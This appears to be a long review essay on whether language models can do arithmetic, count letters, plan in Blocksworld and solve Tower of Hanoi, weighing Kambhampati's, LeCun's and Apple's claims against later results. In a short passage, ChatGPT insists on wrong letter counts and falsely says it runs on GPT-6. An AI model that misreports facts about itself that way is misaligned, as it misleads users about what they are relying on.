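Ordinary models that have to answer immediately are still poor at multiplication in late 2026. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave five small models 16,991 problems, from one digit by one up to three by four, and allowed at most ten tokens for the answer. The best model got 61% right. The wrong answers from one model, Qwen3.5-2B, were off by only 1.1% on average. When it got the tens digit wrong, its digit still matched the correct one in being odd or even 93% of the time, compared with 44%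 for guessing. It had evidently worked out the rough size of the answer and something about its digits without working out the digits themselves.

Balter and Jerzak (2026), in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, measured a problem's difficulty by multiplying its total number of digits by the number that aren't zero. Accuracy was often close to zero once this score passed 100, the score for two five-digit numbers with no zeros. Larger models make such errors too. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 got 127 × 82 wrong (the answer is 10,414) and misjudged whether 11000 has an even number of 1s. These single failures don't show how often the model is wrong. The same paper reports that the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 got 98.6% of products up to 99 × 99 right but was right every time only for numbers up to 42, a limit that matters more than the average to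 someone who wants a calculator.

Good tests of the newest large models that allow written working but not tools are harder to find. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) complains that reliance on outside tools has increasingly overshadowed research into what models can calculate without them.

### Blueberry, cranberry, seventeen

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and advertised it as having PhD-level expertise. That evening the sociologist Kieran Healy asked it how many times the letter b appears in "blueberry". It answered three, and defended the answer when he objected. In *Blueberry Hill* (2025), Healy wrote that he had met PhDs with the same commitment to "their particular blueberry". Sherwood News reported that GPT-5 also included Indiana and Illinois in a list of states with an R in their names.

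ChatGPT at that time sent some questions to a version of GPT-5 that reasons at length and others to a faster version that doesn't, so the blueberry errors weren't evidence about OpenAI's best model. Most other leading models answered the question correctly, although they also process text as tokens. Several people suggested prompts that would have produced the right answer, but Healy was not impressed. Marcus and Davis's objection to better prompts applies here too.

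In April 2026, ChatGPT's official account announced "at long last" that it could count the r's in "strawberry". Users then tried "cranberry", which also has three. ChatGPT told one user that it had one r, and GPT-5.5 answered two when TechRadar repeated the question. In *ChatGPT just announced it can finally pass* (2026), TechRadar suspected that OpenAI had hard-coded a fix for "strawberry". The model may instead have learned the answer from its training data. Since either is possible, a correct answer about "strawberry" is now almost no evidence that a model can count letters. Opper's *How many r are in strawberry* shows four 2026 models answering three, and one of them, Claude Fable 5, spelled out the word and added that the question was a famous test.

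Spelling out a word doesn't always help a model count its letters. In September 2026, ChatGPT's voice mode spelled "seventeen" aloud and insisted that it had three e's when it has four. Landymore (2026), in *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User*, reports that ChatGPT also said it was running on GPT-6. An OpenAI employee replied that it was an older model, GPT-Live-1, which can pass hard questions to a stronger model but hadn't done so.

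In October 2026, Larni and colleagues found that, within one family of models, accuracy at counting the characters in a string rose from 70% with two billion parameters to 96% with 27 billion. Letting models use a chain of thought also raised accuracy on the English words with the most tokens, from 46% to 75%. But when the researchers gave the models a long text and asked for the characters between two numbered positions, the best score was 6.75%.

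### Counting things that all look alike

The best current evidence for a limit on counting comes from Dai and Fan's *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026). They gave 205 models rows of identical items to count, such as the letter a separated by commas, and measured the longest row each model could count correctly more than half the time. The median was 50 items. Claude Fable 5 reached 317, and the best model reached 627. Beyond that limit, a model's accuracy collapsed within a narrow range of lengths.

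For the 77 models that Dai and Fan could run with reasoning on or off, the median improvement from reasoning was zero, although it used 224 times as many tokens. They suggest that a model can't match its notes to particular items when the items are identical. After writing "40 so far", it has to find the fortieth "a" again, and that "a" looks like all the others. The letters of "strawberry" are easier to keep track of because most of them differ from their neighbours. A person would put a pencil mark under each item, but a model can't mark its prompt.

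The limit also depended on trivial details, so it doesn't seem to be a fixed capacity for counting. One model could count to 89 when commas separated the items but only to 19 when section signs did. The information may still be present, since Bai and Mehrotra, in *Count Me If You Can*, could read the count from activity inside two models when the models gave the wrong answer. These results are better evidence than the strawberry question that language models can't count, but they support that claim only beyond a few hundred identical items and for the models tested so far.

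### Does a calculator count?

A chatbot that sends 47,323 × 19,223 to a calculator will get the right answer, but this contradicts a claim about language models only if the claim covered the whole product. Marcus's claim was about the model, so he can fairly discount a success that came from a calculator. He can't discount o1's success in the same way, because the model itself writes its chain of thought. His best reply is that decent accuracy is not reliability, and he had said in advance that 70% "sucks" for multiplication.

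Wolfram had recommended tools from the start. In March 2023, when OpenAI let ChatGPT send questions to Wolfram|Alpha, he repeated in *ChatGPT Gets Its Wolfram Superpowers* that ChatGPT "can't itself be expected to do actual nontrivial computations". With the connection, it now gave the right distance between Chicago and Tokyo. He had predicted this result, and he was also selling the tool. The model must still notice that a question needs calculating and phrase it correctly. For example, the voice model that miscounted letters in "seventeen" had a stronger model available and didn't use it.

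Tools make the original claims harder to test, because a chatbot may run code without showing it. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the model can do the task by itself, unless the tester has switched tools off.

Dziri stood by the explanation in *Faith and Fate* but still hedged it. In January 2025 she told Quanta Magazine that models "might not be able to reason beyond what they have seen" on hard tasks, and that "we can probably fix them" if researchers work out how models do these tasks. The magazine went further and described a chain of thought as a way to do "more sophisticated pattern matching". If that phrase covers every way of getting a sum right, it has the same fault as LeCun's lookup table.

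In August 2023, Bob Carpenter wrote on a statistics blog that he had taught GPT-4 to multiply three-digit numbers by giving it worked steps, much as one would teach a child, but couldn't get it to multiply four-digit numbers. He cut "but not 4-digit multiplication" from the end of the post's title, leaving *ChatGPT (4) can do 3-digit multiplication*, because he realised he had shown only that his own prompt didn't work.

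## Kambhampati and the claim that language models cannot plan

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, works on automated planning, in which a program finds a sequence of actions that will achieve a goal. Since 2022 his group has argued that language models can't do this by themselves. Marcus and Davis had judged about 150 answers by eye, but Kambhampati's group used hundreds of problems and had software check every plan. Kambhampati also explained why he thought the models failed and proposed a way to test that explanation, so later results are fairly direct evidence for or against it.

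### What counts as a plan

A planning problem consists of a set of possible actions, an initial state and a goal. A state is a set of facts, such as "C is on A". Each action has preconditions, which are the facts that must hold before it can be carried out, and effects, which are the facts it adds and deletes. Carrying out action a in state s removes the facts in del(a) and then adds those in add(a), which gives the new state (s − del(a)) ∪ add(a). A plan is valid if each action's preconditions hold when its turn comes and the final state includes the goal.

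In Blocksworld, a standard test problem, a hand moves blocks one at a time. Suppose C sits on A, B stands beside them on the table, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. To unstack C from A, C must be on A, nothing may be on C, and the hand must be empty. Afterwards the hand is holding C and nothing is on A. The whole plan has six actions:

1. Unstack C from A.
2. Put C on the table.
3. Pick up B.
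4. Stack B on C.
5. Pick up A.
6. Stack A on B.

This problem is well known among planning researchers, who call it the Sussman anomaly. A solver that deals with the two parts of the goal separately has to undo its own work. If it gets A onto B first, B can't move until A comes off again. If it puts B on C while C is still on A, A is stuck at the bottom of the pile. In *Can LLMs Reason & Plan?*, the slides for an April talk, Kambhampati (2024) said that language models "seem to fall flat" on the problem.

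A simple way to avoid the trap is to put every block on the table and then build the goal from the bottom up. This takes at most four actions per block and no trial and error, though the plan may be longer than necessary. Any valid plan passes the Blocksworld tests below, so a model that could follow this method would pass them.

### From "current capabilities" to "cannot"

The group's claim grew stronger between 2022 and 2024. Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues first made it in June 2022, in *Large Language Models Still Can't Plan*. Despite the title, they reported only that simple planning tasks were "far beyond the current capabilities of LLMs". They had tested just the base version of GPT-3, and they hoped other researchers would try the same tests on other models.

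A year later, *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) concluded that language models can't plan in "autonomous mode", meaning without help from a person or another program. This condition rules out the repeated prompting that Davis had objected to. The group compared such prompting to the case of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from its questioners.

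In 2024 Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues made the claim general, writing in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* that language models "cannot, by themselves, do planning". They gave the same reason as LeCun, that a model spends the same time on every token however hard the question is, and concluded that such a system "cannot possibly be doing principled reasoning on its own". That is an impossibility claim, but the paper also says, more cautiously, that models are "unlikely" to acquire such abilities by themselves.

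But a plan is many tokens long, and the method of putting every block on the table requires little work for each action, so the argument doesn't explain why a model should fail to stack five blocks. Kambhampati and colleagues partly anticipated this objection in a footnote, published before OpenAI released o1. They wrote that anyone thinking of chain-of-thought prompts or "training with step-by-step data" is "essentially changing the nature of the original prompt/training".

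Kambhampati's group also made the narrower, true claim that a language model can't guarantee its plans are correct. A classical planning program derives its plan from a formal description of the actions, so the plan is sure to work if the description is accurate. To address this, the group proposed LLM-Modulo, a system in which a model suggests plans and a separate program checks them and sends back the errors. But "cannot plan" can't mean "cannot guarantee a correct plan", because a person stacking blocks can't guarantee one either. Under that definition, no number of correct plans would count against the claim.

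### PlanBench and Mystery Blocksworld

The 2022 tests grew into *PlanBench* (2022), a benchmark for "reasoning about actions and change". The original paper had seven kinds of question, including finding an optimal plan, predicting what a series of actions would do, and replanning after an unexpected change. The group repeated the basic task, finding any plan that works, on each new model. This test has 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, and their shortest plans have two to 16 actions. The prompt explains the rules in English, and a program called VAL then checks the model's plan one action at a time.

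Given one worked example, GPT-4 solved 206 of the 600 problems (34%), and GPT-3 solved six. GPT-4 also solved 28 of 200 delivery problems. Valmeekam and colleagues then trained GPT-3 further on 1,000 solved Blocksworld problems, after which it solved 122 of the 600. They did not consider this a major effect, since GPT-3 still failed on about 80% of the problems, but it was a twentyfold improvement from a small amount of training.

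The group then hid the meaning of the words. In Mystery Blocksworld, picking up a block becomes "attack", putting it down becomes "succumb", and stacking and unstacking become "overcome" and "feast". A block that is on another "craves" it. The plan above becomes "feast C from A, succumb C, attack B, overcome B from C, attack A, overcome A from B". The rules have the same structure as before, so a classical planner does equally well on both versions. GPT-4 solved 26 of the 600 problems when given an example and only one when given none.

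Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, took this as support for a theory he called "approximate retrieval". In his view, a language model reconstructs likely text word by word, mixing pieces of its training text, rather than returning exactly what was stored, as a database does. It can therefore produce a new answer without having worked it out. He compared it to a job applicant who can say why manhole covers are round because they have read collections of interview questions. If GPT-4 was drawing on what people have written about stacking blocks, its score should collapse when the familiar words are replaced.

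This was a fair test to propose, but a model's score could collapse for other reasons. The obfuscated rules are hard to read, with conditions such as "Province object, Planet object, Harmony", so a model might fail because it has lost track of them. Kambhampati's slides offer some evidence against this. Five people each tried one of the obfuscated problems, with a $15 bonus for a valid plan, and all five succeeded. The group also gave GPT-4 a key that translated the strange words back into blocks and hands, which raised its score only to 10%. This result counts less against GPT-4 than it seems to, because the model solved only about 35% of the problems in plain English, and perfect translation could not have raised its score much above that.

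Better evidence that GPT-4 couldn't plan came from prompts, described in the slides, that explained how to put all the blocks on the table and then build the tower. GPT-4 didn't apply this method to new problems in general, although with alphabetical towers it stacked 12 out of 12 correctly. The method requires no searching, so the failure can't have been due to the difficulty of searching through possible plans, which Valmeekam and colleagues had given as part of the explanation in 2023. GPT-4 evidently had trouble applying a simple procedure to a new case.

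Kambhampati also explained in advance why some successes would not change his mind. He wrote that if further training on planning problems led to better plans, this would only turn planning into retrieval from memory, which "doesn't prove that LLMs are able to plan". He is right about a model that has practised on the same few problems. But people also learn to plan through practice, and his objection doesn't help us tell a model that remembers solutions from one that has learned a method. His test with unfamiliar names is more useful because it can at least partly distinguish them.

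### o1 and the reasoning models

The group tested o1-preview, the first public version of o1, within about a week of its release. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reported that it solved 97.8% of the 600 plain problems, compared with 62.6% for Llama 3.1 405B, the best earlier model tested. On Mystery Blocksworld, where none of the earlier models in the comparison had reached 5%, o1-preview solved 52.8%. The published version of that test might have been in its training data, so the group also made a new version that replaced the names with random strings. o1-preview solved 37.3% of those problems.

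Longer problems were much harder for o1-preview. On 110 problems with six to 20 blocks, whose shortest plans had between 20 and 40 actions, it solved 23.6%, and most of those needed fewer than 28 actions. The paper includes one of o1-preview's plans for a tower of six blocks. The plan removes the top two blocks correctly but then puts one of them on C, which still has another block on it, so the fourth action is invalid. Most of the rest is sound, and replacing three of the 22 actions with "put B on the table" would have given the shortest possible plan.

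o1-preview was also poor at recognising when no plan exists. Valmeekam and colleagues altered 100 problems so that the goal was impossible, for instance by requiring C to be on D and D to be on C. It said so in 27 cases and produced a full plan in 54. In one answer it claimed that A was "on" C because it was somewhere above C in the tower. With random names it identified only 16 of the 100 impossible problems, and it wrongly called 11.5% of the solvable ones impossible.

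The group called the improvement "quantum" but "not general or robust". They pointed out that 100 problems cost $42 with o1-preview and $1.80 with GPT-4, while the classical planner Fast Downward solved all 600 on a personal computer in about a quarter of a second each. They also distinguished earlier systems, which they described as large language models and approximate retrievers, from o1, which they called a "large reasoning model" that seemed to be an approximate reasoner and was "fundamentally different in nature".

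This distinction keeps o1's result from counting against the old claim, but the group had reasons for drawing it. OpenAI had presented o1 as the start of a new series, and the researcher François Chollet would soon describe its successor, o3, as a similar break with earlier models. The footnote about step-by-step training also shows that Kambhampati and colleagues hadn't invented the exception after seeing o1's score. They were less cautious in the April slides, where they wrote that there is "little reason to believe" that training a model on solutions together with the search that led to them would generalise. o1 learned differently, by reinforcement learning on its own attempts, but its 37% on random names suggests that a model can learn something general from practice at working through problems.

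### Fresh problems, checked by machine

The best evidence that language models can now plan is in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), which Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp updated in 2026 with newer models. They generated 45 new problems in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, 360 in all. The Blocksworld problems had up to 477 blocks. Each model had one attempt at each problem, without tools, and the worked examples in the prompt came from other domains. The researchers checked the plans with VAL, a plan validator.

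GPT-3.5 solved none of the 360 problems. GPT-4.1 solved 20, GPT-5 solved 205 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245. The best of the three classical planners, Scorpion Maidu, solved 234 with a limit of 30 minutes per problem. Corrêa and Seipp had helped write Scorpion Maidu, so they had no obvious motive to make it look bad.

Corrêa and colleagues then replaced every name with a random string. GPT-4.1 solved nothing, GPT-5 fell to 152, and DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, fell from 157 to 93. Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231. The table shows Gemini's results out of 45 in each domain, next to those of the best planner in that domain. The last column shows whether Gemini identified the domain in its chain of thought when the names were random.

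| Domain | Best planner | Gemini, normal names | Gemini, random names | Domain identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld: stacking blocks | 29 | 34 | 31 | Yes |
| Floortile: robots painting a floor | 21 | 25 | 18 | Yes |
| Sokoban: pushing boxes into place | 22 | 15 | 14 | Yes |
| Transport: delivering packages | 33 | 30 | 34 | Yes |
| Childsnack: sandwiches for children with allergies | 31 | 44 | 40 | No |
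| Miconic: running a lift | 45 | 36 | 35 | No |
| Rovers: collecting samples on a planet | 34 | 16 | 15 | No |
| Spanner: collecting spanners to tighten nuts | 38 | 45 | 44 | No |

Gemini leads by only 11 problems overall, with one attempt per problem, so another run might reverse the order. Someone who knew in advance which of the three planners suited each domain would have solved 253 problems. But language models don't have to beat the best specialised software to contradict the claim that they can't plan.

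The planners were clearly better in Rovers, Sokoban and Miconic. Sokoban is the sort of problem Kambhampati had in mind when he said that models can't search. The player can push boxes but can't pull them, so one careless push may make the goal unreachable. Corrêa and colleagues note that models do especially well where a plan repeats the same pattern of actions, as in Childsnack and Spanner. But the need to search doesn't explain the failures in Miconic, because a lift can fetch the passengers one at a time. Some Miconic plans have more than 1,400 steps, so Gemini may have made mistakes along the way.

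The models also need far more computing resources. The planners had 8 gigabytes of memory and one processor core each, and typically finished within seconds. DeepSeek-R1 needs over 1,000 gigabytes of memory on graphics chips. Planners are also still decisively better when the plan must be the shortest possible. Anyone who already has a formal description of a problem should still use a planner, as Kambhampati recommends, but the reasons are efficiency and reliability, which don't show that models can't do the task.

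New problems and random names don't entirely rule out help from memory, because the rules of Sokoban keep their structure whatever the names are. Corrêa and colleagues therefore read Gemini's chains of thought. With random names, Gemini consistently identified four of the domains and never the other four. It solved seven fewer problems in each group than it had with the original names, falling from 104 to 97 in the domains it identified and from 141 to 134 in the others. If it had succeeded mainly by recognising old domains, its score should have fallen much further in the four it didn't identify.

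### Approximate retrieval after the successes

Results on Kambhampati's test therefore now count against his theory, at least as he stated it in early 2024. He had said that unfamiliar names would expose approximate retrieval, and with GPT-4 they did. But Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 6% of its successes. GPT-5 lost 26% and DeepSeek-R1 lost 41%, so he could fairly say that these models still rely partly on meaningful names.

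In 2026 Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that reasoning models, too, perform approximate retrieval, which he placed "somewhere in the middle" between pattern matching and reasoning, though closer to the former. He suggested that a model trained on enough examples of step-by-step working can imitate the steps and produce a plausible result without learning the underlying procedure. He calls the point where this imitation fails the "inference horizon", and thinks Apple's researchers encountered it in their 2025 puzzle study.

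This version is harder to test, for the same reason as LeCun's lookup table. The 2024 theory predicted what would make a model fail, but the new one is also consistent with valid plans on new problems with random names. An inference horizon would be testable if someone specified where it was for a given model and what would move it, but Kambhampati hasn't given a figure, and the horizon keeps moving further out with newer models.

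He also told the magazine that reasoning models are language models with more specific training and "no extra magic", but his group said in 2024 that o1 was fundamentally different, and he can't consistently hold both views. If reasoning models are language models, the claim that language models can't plan by themselves is false. If they are a different kind of system, the claim applies only to models without that training, and it has held up fairly well for those. GPT-4.1, a 2025 model that doesn't write a long chain of thought before answering, solved only 20 of Corrêa and colleagues' problems, and none with random names.

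Kambhampati's best defence is that he was largely right about what the models needed. In 2024, before o1, he and his colleagues proposed training models on plans that an external checker had approved, and argued that a model couldn't improve just by criticising its own plans. DeepSeek-R1's training was similar, in that it rewarded attempts whose final answers passed a separate check. The group now describes such training as moving the checker from LLM-Modulo into the training phase. They can fairly claim partial credit for this, but Gemini still produced its plans itself, since it answered without an external checker.

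When the magazine asked him about the unit distance problem, which OpenAI's model solved in May 2026, Kambhampati said, "We are in wondrous times." He doesn't deny that the models work, and says he only sounds negative "because everybody else is way too positive". He objects that people credit models with abilities on the assumption that the claims will eventually come true, which he calls "investment" and not science. He didn't say that his own claim about planning had been wrong, but he has moved from disputing what the models can do to disputing how they do it.

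### Whether the chain of thought means anything

Kambhampati's main argument is now about the text that reasoning models write before answering. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2026) accepts that this text improves the answers but denies that it has to be a record of reasoning. Kambhampati compares it to mumbling to oneself to jog one's memory. The group developed this argument after o1 had succeeded, but unlike the extended idea of retrieval, it makes predictions, which the group has tested.

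In one set of experiments, Kambhampati's group trained transformers to find paths through mazes. The training data for each maze included the steps of A*, a standard search method, followed by the path it found. Because A* has exact rules, a program could check whether the steps a model wrote were valid and led to its answer. The steps often failed this check, even when the path was right. The group then trained other models on data that paired each maze with the search steps for a different maze. These models found paths about as well as those trained on the correct steps, and sometimes better. Accuracy dipped only when the training data mixed correct and swapped steps. The group suggests that a consistent pattern in the steps helps the models, regardless of its meaning.

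A long chain of thought also doesn't necessarily mean that the problem was hard. A model trained on complicated mazes sometimes wrote until it reached its length limit when given a grid with no walls, although A* would have needed hardly any steps.

Other groups have found similar results. Quanta Magazine describes a 2024 paper from New York University in which strings of dots could replace a readable chain of thought. In a 2025 study of open reasoning models, between 30% and 60% of the steps had "minimal causal impact" on the answers to mathematics questions, though a large share of the steps did affect the answer.

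The maze results are convincing for the models tested, but those models were built for a single task and trained on traces the researchers had chosen. A network that can find a path without writing down anything useful doesn't need meaningful steps. Meaningful steps may matter more when the model can't solve a problem without them, as in Hahn's PARITY task with a very long string. Outside researchers can't easily check this on the best models because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't publish the raw text. For the unit distance proof, OpenAI released a rewritten summary. The group concludes only that the text doesn't "necessarily have to have any interpretable meaning".

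Users therefore have good reason not to trust an answer just because the working looks sensible. In another of the group's experiments, people who saw the model's working were more likely to accept its answer, even when the answer was wrong. But this is weak evidence about whether a model can plan, because VAL ignores the working and checks only the actions.

But it does weaken one piece of evidence against Kambhampati. Corrêa and colleagues inferred from Gemini's chain of thought that it hadn't recognised Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner. If the chain of thought needn't reflect what happens inside the model, Gemini could have recognised them without mentioning it. All eight domains were public before Google trained it, and a company can easily generate practice problems for a public domain. Kambhampati joked about this in his 2024 slides, where he proposed having a planner solve "a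 trillion Blocksworld problems" and training GPT-4 on the solutions.

Researchers could avoid the difficulty by inventing domains whose rules don't match any published puzzle and keeping them private until the test. Neither random names nor the chain of thought would then matter much, because the model would have no old domain to recognise. If models failed on such domains while planners solved them, there would be much stronger evidence for Kambhampati's theory than there is now. If models did about as well as on Spanner and Childsnack, it would be hard to explain their results as retrieval.

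## Tower of Hanoi and the argument that errors accumulate

Yann LeCun argues that errors accumulate in models that write one token after another, which he calls auto-regressive. In *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) showed a slide that read "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed." He reasoned that if each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which falls towards zero as n grows. He added that this is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". He named no task, but the claim covers every model of this design, whatever its size.

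### What the formula assumes

Dziri and colleagues had used the same formula to argue that models would fail at long multiplications, and LeCun's slide cites them. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, restates the formula as a half-life, the number of tokens at which the chance of a fully correct answer drops to 50%. The half-life is about 0.69 divided by the error rate per token. At an error rate of 1% it is about 70 tokens, and at 0.1% it is about 700, or roughly a page of text.

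Even if its assumptions hold, the formula doesn't set a fixed limit, because halving e doubles the half-life. As with Hahn's theorem about parity, the model is certain to fail only if the length can grow indefinitely.

The argument's assumptions don't hold very well either. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) gives a formal version in which each prompt has exactly one correct response. That suits arithmetic, but a question about the capital of France can be answered correctly in many wordings. LeCun's slide allows for this by showing a tree of correct answers, but the more answers count as correct, the fewer tokens can make an answer wrong.

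Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that most of the risk of error comes from a small share of tokens. They cite a measurement that about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depend heavily on distant context, and they expect the number of such tokens to grow more slowly than the text. If a 1,000-token answer had only 20 risky tokens, and the model got each wrong 1% of the time, the answer would be right 82% of the time (0.99^20). If all 1,000 were risky, it would be right only 0.004% of the time. The argument is still partly a guess, since they admit that nobody has measured all the quantities in their model on one benchmark. If the share of risky tokens stayed at 9% as the text grew, the chance of success would still fall exponentially, only more slowly.

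Errors also come in clusters. Suppose a model makes no mistakes on half of its questions but gets 2% of tokens wrong on the rest. Its average error rate is 1%, so the formula gives it a 0.7% chance of a flawless 500-token answer, but it would produce one about half the time. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, notes that LeCun called independence between errors a strong assumption when he made the argument on Lex Fridman's podcast in 2024. The Harvard slide omits that caveat.

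The most serious problem with the argument is that models can correct themselves. In the comments on *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”*, a 2023 forum post, Gwern called LeCun "trivially wrong", because a model that writes out its working can make a mistake, notice it and still finish with the right answer. The chance of ending up wrong then rises and falls again, which the formula doesn't allow. Miranda suggests modelling this with two states, on track and off track. If an on-track model goes wrong with probability e at each step, and an off-track one recovers with probability r, the chance of being on track settles at r/(r + e), however long the answer gets. If e is 1% and r is 10%, that chance is about 91%.

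A commenter called Razied had defended LeCun with a better argument, which doesn't assume that errors are independent. A model learns from text that people wrote, but in a long answer it has to continue its own text. Suppose it is analysing a chess game and writes that a queen has been captured when the queen is still on the board. Chess books don't contain that mistake, so the model is now continuing text unlike what it learned from and will probably make more mistakes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) later reported that models did make more mistakes when the text in front of them contained their own earlier ones, and that making the models larger didn't fix this.

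Sinha and colleagues reported that reasoning before answering reduced the effect. Razied had thought fixing it would require an enormous collection of models' mistakes with corrections, and that such a collection was "unlikely to ever exist". Reinforcement learning supplies something similar, because the model practises on its own attempts, including ones where it has to recover from a mistake.

### Why each disk doubles the work

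The Tower of Hanoi gives a model less chance to recover from an error. The puzzle has three pegs and a stack of n disks, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a disk on a smaller one. To do this, the player must move the top n − 1 disks to the middle peg, move the largest disk to the third peg, and then move the other n − 1 disks on top of it. So if M(n) is the smallest number of moves, M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1. Since M(1) = 1, this gives M(n) = 2^n − 1.

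The table shows how fast this grows. It assumes a model needs ten tokens to write each move. The last column gives the chance of a flawless list for a solver that gets each move wrong 0.1% of the time, independently of the others.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens to list them | Chance of a flawless list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 2% |
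| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | Almost zero |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | About 10 million | Almost zero |

This solver usually succeeds with eight disks and hardly ever with 12, although it is equally accurate on every move. A sudden collapse in its success rate is therefore not enough to show that a solver doesn't understand the puzzle.

### Apple's four puzzles

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported such a collapse in *The Illusion of Thinking*. They tested reasoning models on the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles. In Checker Jumping, a row of red checkers and a row of blue ones have to swap places. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The fourth puzzle was Blocks World, a version of Kambhampati's test. The researchers could make each puzzle harder by adding pieces,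 without changing the rules. A program checked every move, and a single illegal move counted as failure. Only the Blocks World prompts asked for the shortest solution.

The reasoning models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, a smaller model derived from R1, and o3-mini at two settings. Shojaee and colleagues also tested Claude with its reasoning switched off and DeepSeek-V3, which has the same underlying network as R1. They collected 25 answers from each model at each puzzle size and let the Claude and DeepSeek models write up to 64,000 tokens.

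Every model did well on small puzzles and failed almost completely beyond a certain size. Claude was nearly perfect with five disks and solved almost nothing with eight. R1 solved 18.2% of its attempts with eight disks and almost none with nine. The models failed much sooner on the less familiar puzzles. Most solved almost no River Crossing puzzles with three pairs, which take 11 moves, or Checker Jumping puzzles with four checkers of each colour, which take 24. On the smallest puzzles, the models that didn't reason first performed at least as well as those that did. Reasoning helped with medium-sized puzzles, but the models that reasoned also failed once the puzzles were large enough.

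As the puzzles approached the size at which a model's accuracy collapsed, the model also began to write less before answering, even though it had plenty of tokens left. When Shojaee and colleagues put the solution algorithm in the prompt for the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, the models' accuracy still collapsed at about the same sizes.

These results fit LeCun's conclusion better than they fit his formula. With 10 disks, Claude typically made its first mistake after about 100 moves, but with 12 it failed before the 50th. If the error rate per move were constant, as the formula assumes, adding disks wouldn't make the first mistake come earlier. Accuracy also fell faster than it would with a constant error rate. If Claude succeeded 95% of the time with five disks, a constant rate would give it about 66% with eight (0.95^(255/31)), but it scored close to zero. GPT-4's scores on long multiplication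 had also fallen too steeply to fit the formula.

### How much the paper claimed

Shojaee and colleagues were fairly careful about the future. They reported that models failed, and suggested the failure might be permanent only by writing that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". They also listed as a limitation that the puzzles are "a narrow slice of reasoning tasks". The title and the phrase "complete accuracy collapse" made the paper's claim sound stronger than it was.

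Marcus went further in *A knockout blow for LLMs?*, calling the paper "pretty devastating to LLMs" and saying the chances of models like Claude or o3 reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) "seem truly remote". People often quote his title without the question mark. He didn't claim that language models would never solve the puzzle with eight disks, and he expected them to remain useful for coding, brainstorming and writing for at least a decade. He thought the results confirmed what he had argued since 1998, that neural networks generalise well within the range of their training data but badly outside it.

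Marcus also noted that many people fail with eight disks too, which he considered the weakness in the paper's argument. He answered that people invented computers to do such tedious work reliably, and that AGI should combine human adaptability with a computer's reliability. That is reasonable to want from a product, but failing the puzzle still doesn't show that a model can't reason, since people who lose their place among the 255 moves obviously can.

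Iman Mirzadeh, one of the paper's two lead authors, defended the inference in a message that Marcus published. Mirzadeh said that the models had failed even when given the algorithm, and that their thoughts showed "their process is not logical and intelligent". Mirzadeh also said the argument wasn't that people have no limits.

This relies heavily on the test that supplied the algorithm, and that test is weaker evidence than it looks. The models had almost certainly learned the method for the Tower of Hanoi already, so supplying it added little. Shojaee and colleagues answered this objection with Checker Jumping, which is less familiar. But the algorithm they supplied for Checker Jumping tries one legal move after another and backs up when it gets stuck. A model that followed it would still have to do the whole search, which can take many more steps than the solution. The Hanoi result shows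 that these models couldn't carry out a known procedure for 255 moves, but not that they couldn't follow it at all.

### Which objections held up

The best-known reply, Lawsen's *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), appeared within days. Lawsen raised three main objections and credited the model Claude Opus with most of the writing.

One objection was correct. Shojaee and colleagues at Apple had tested River Crossing with six or more pairs and a boat for three, but with a boat that size, the puzzle has no solution for more than five pairs. They had therefore marked models as failing on puzzles that can't be solved. In the revised version of their paper, they dropped these cases and explained that larger groups need a boat for four, which changes the structure of the puzzle, but they didn't say outright that the original instances were unsolvable. They replied that the finding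 stands because most models had already failed with three pairs.

That reply is right about the models they tested, but another model available at the time did better. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable versions of the puzzle. It had little trouble with three pairs and a boat for two, and it reliably solved the puzzle for 100 pairs and a boat for four. The 100-pair version needs no planning, because one pair can stay aboard and ferry the others across a pair at a time, in 197 crossings. Gemini struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three, which has few solutions. Still, a model that can repeat a pattern correctly for nearly 200 steps has a very low error rate on simple steps.

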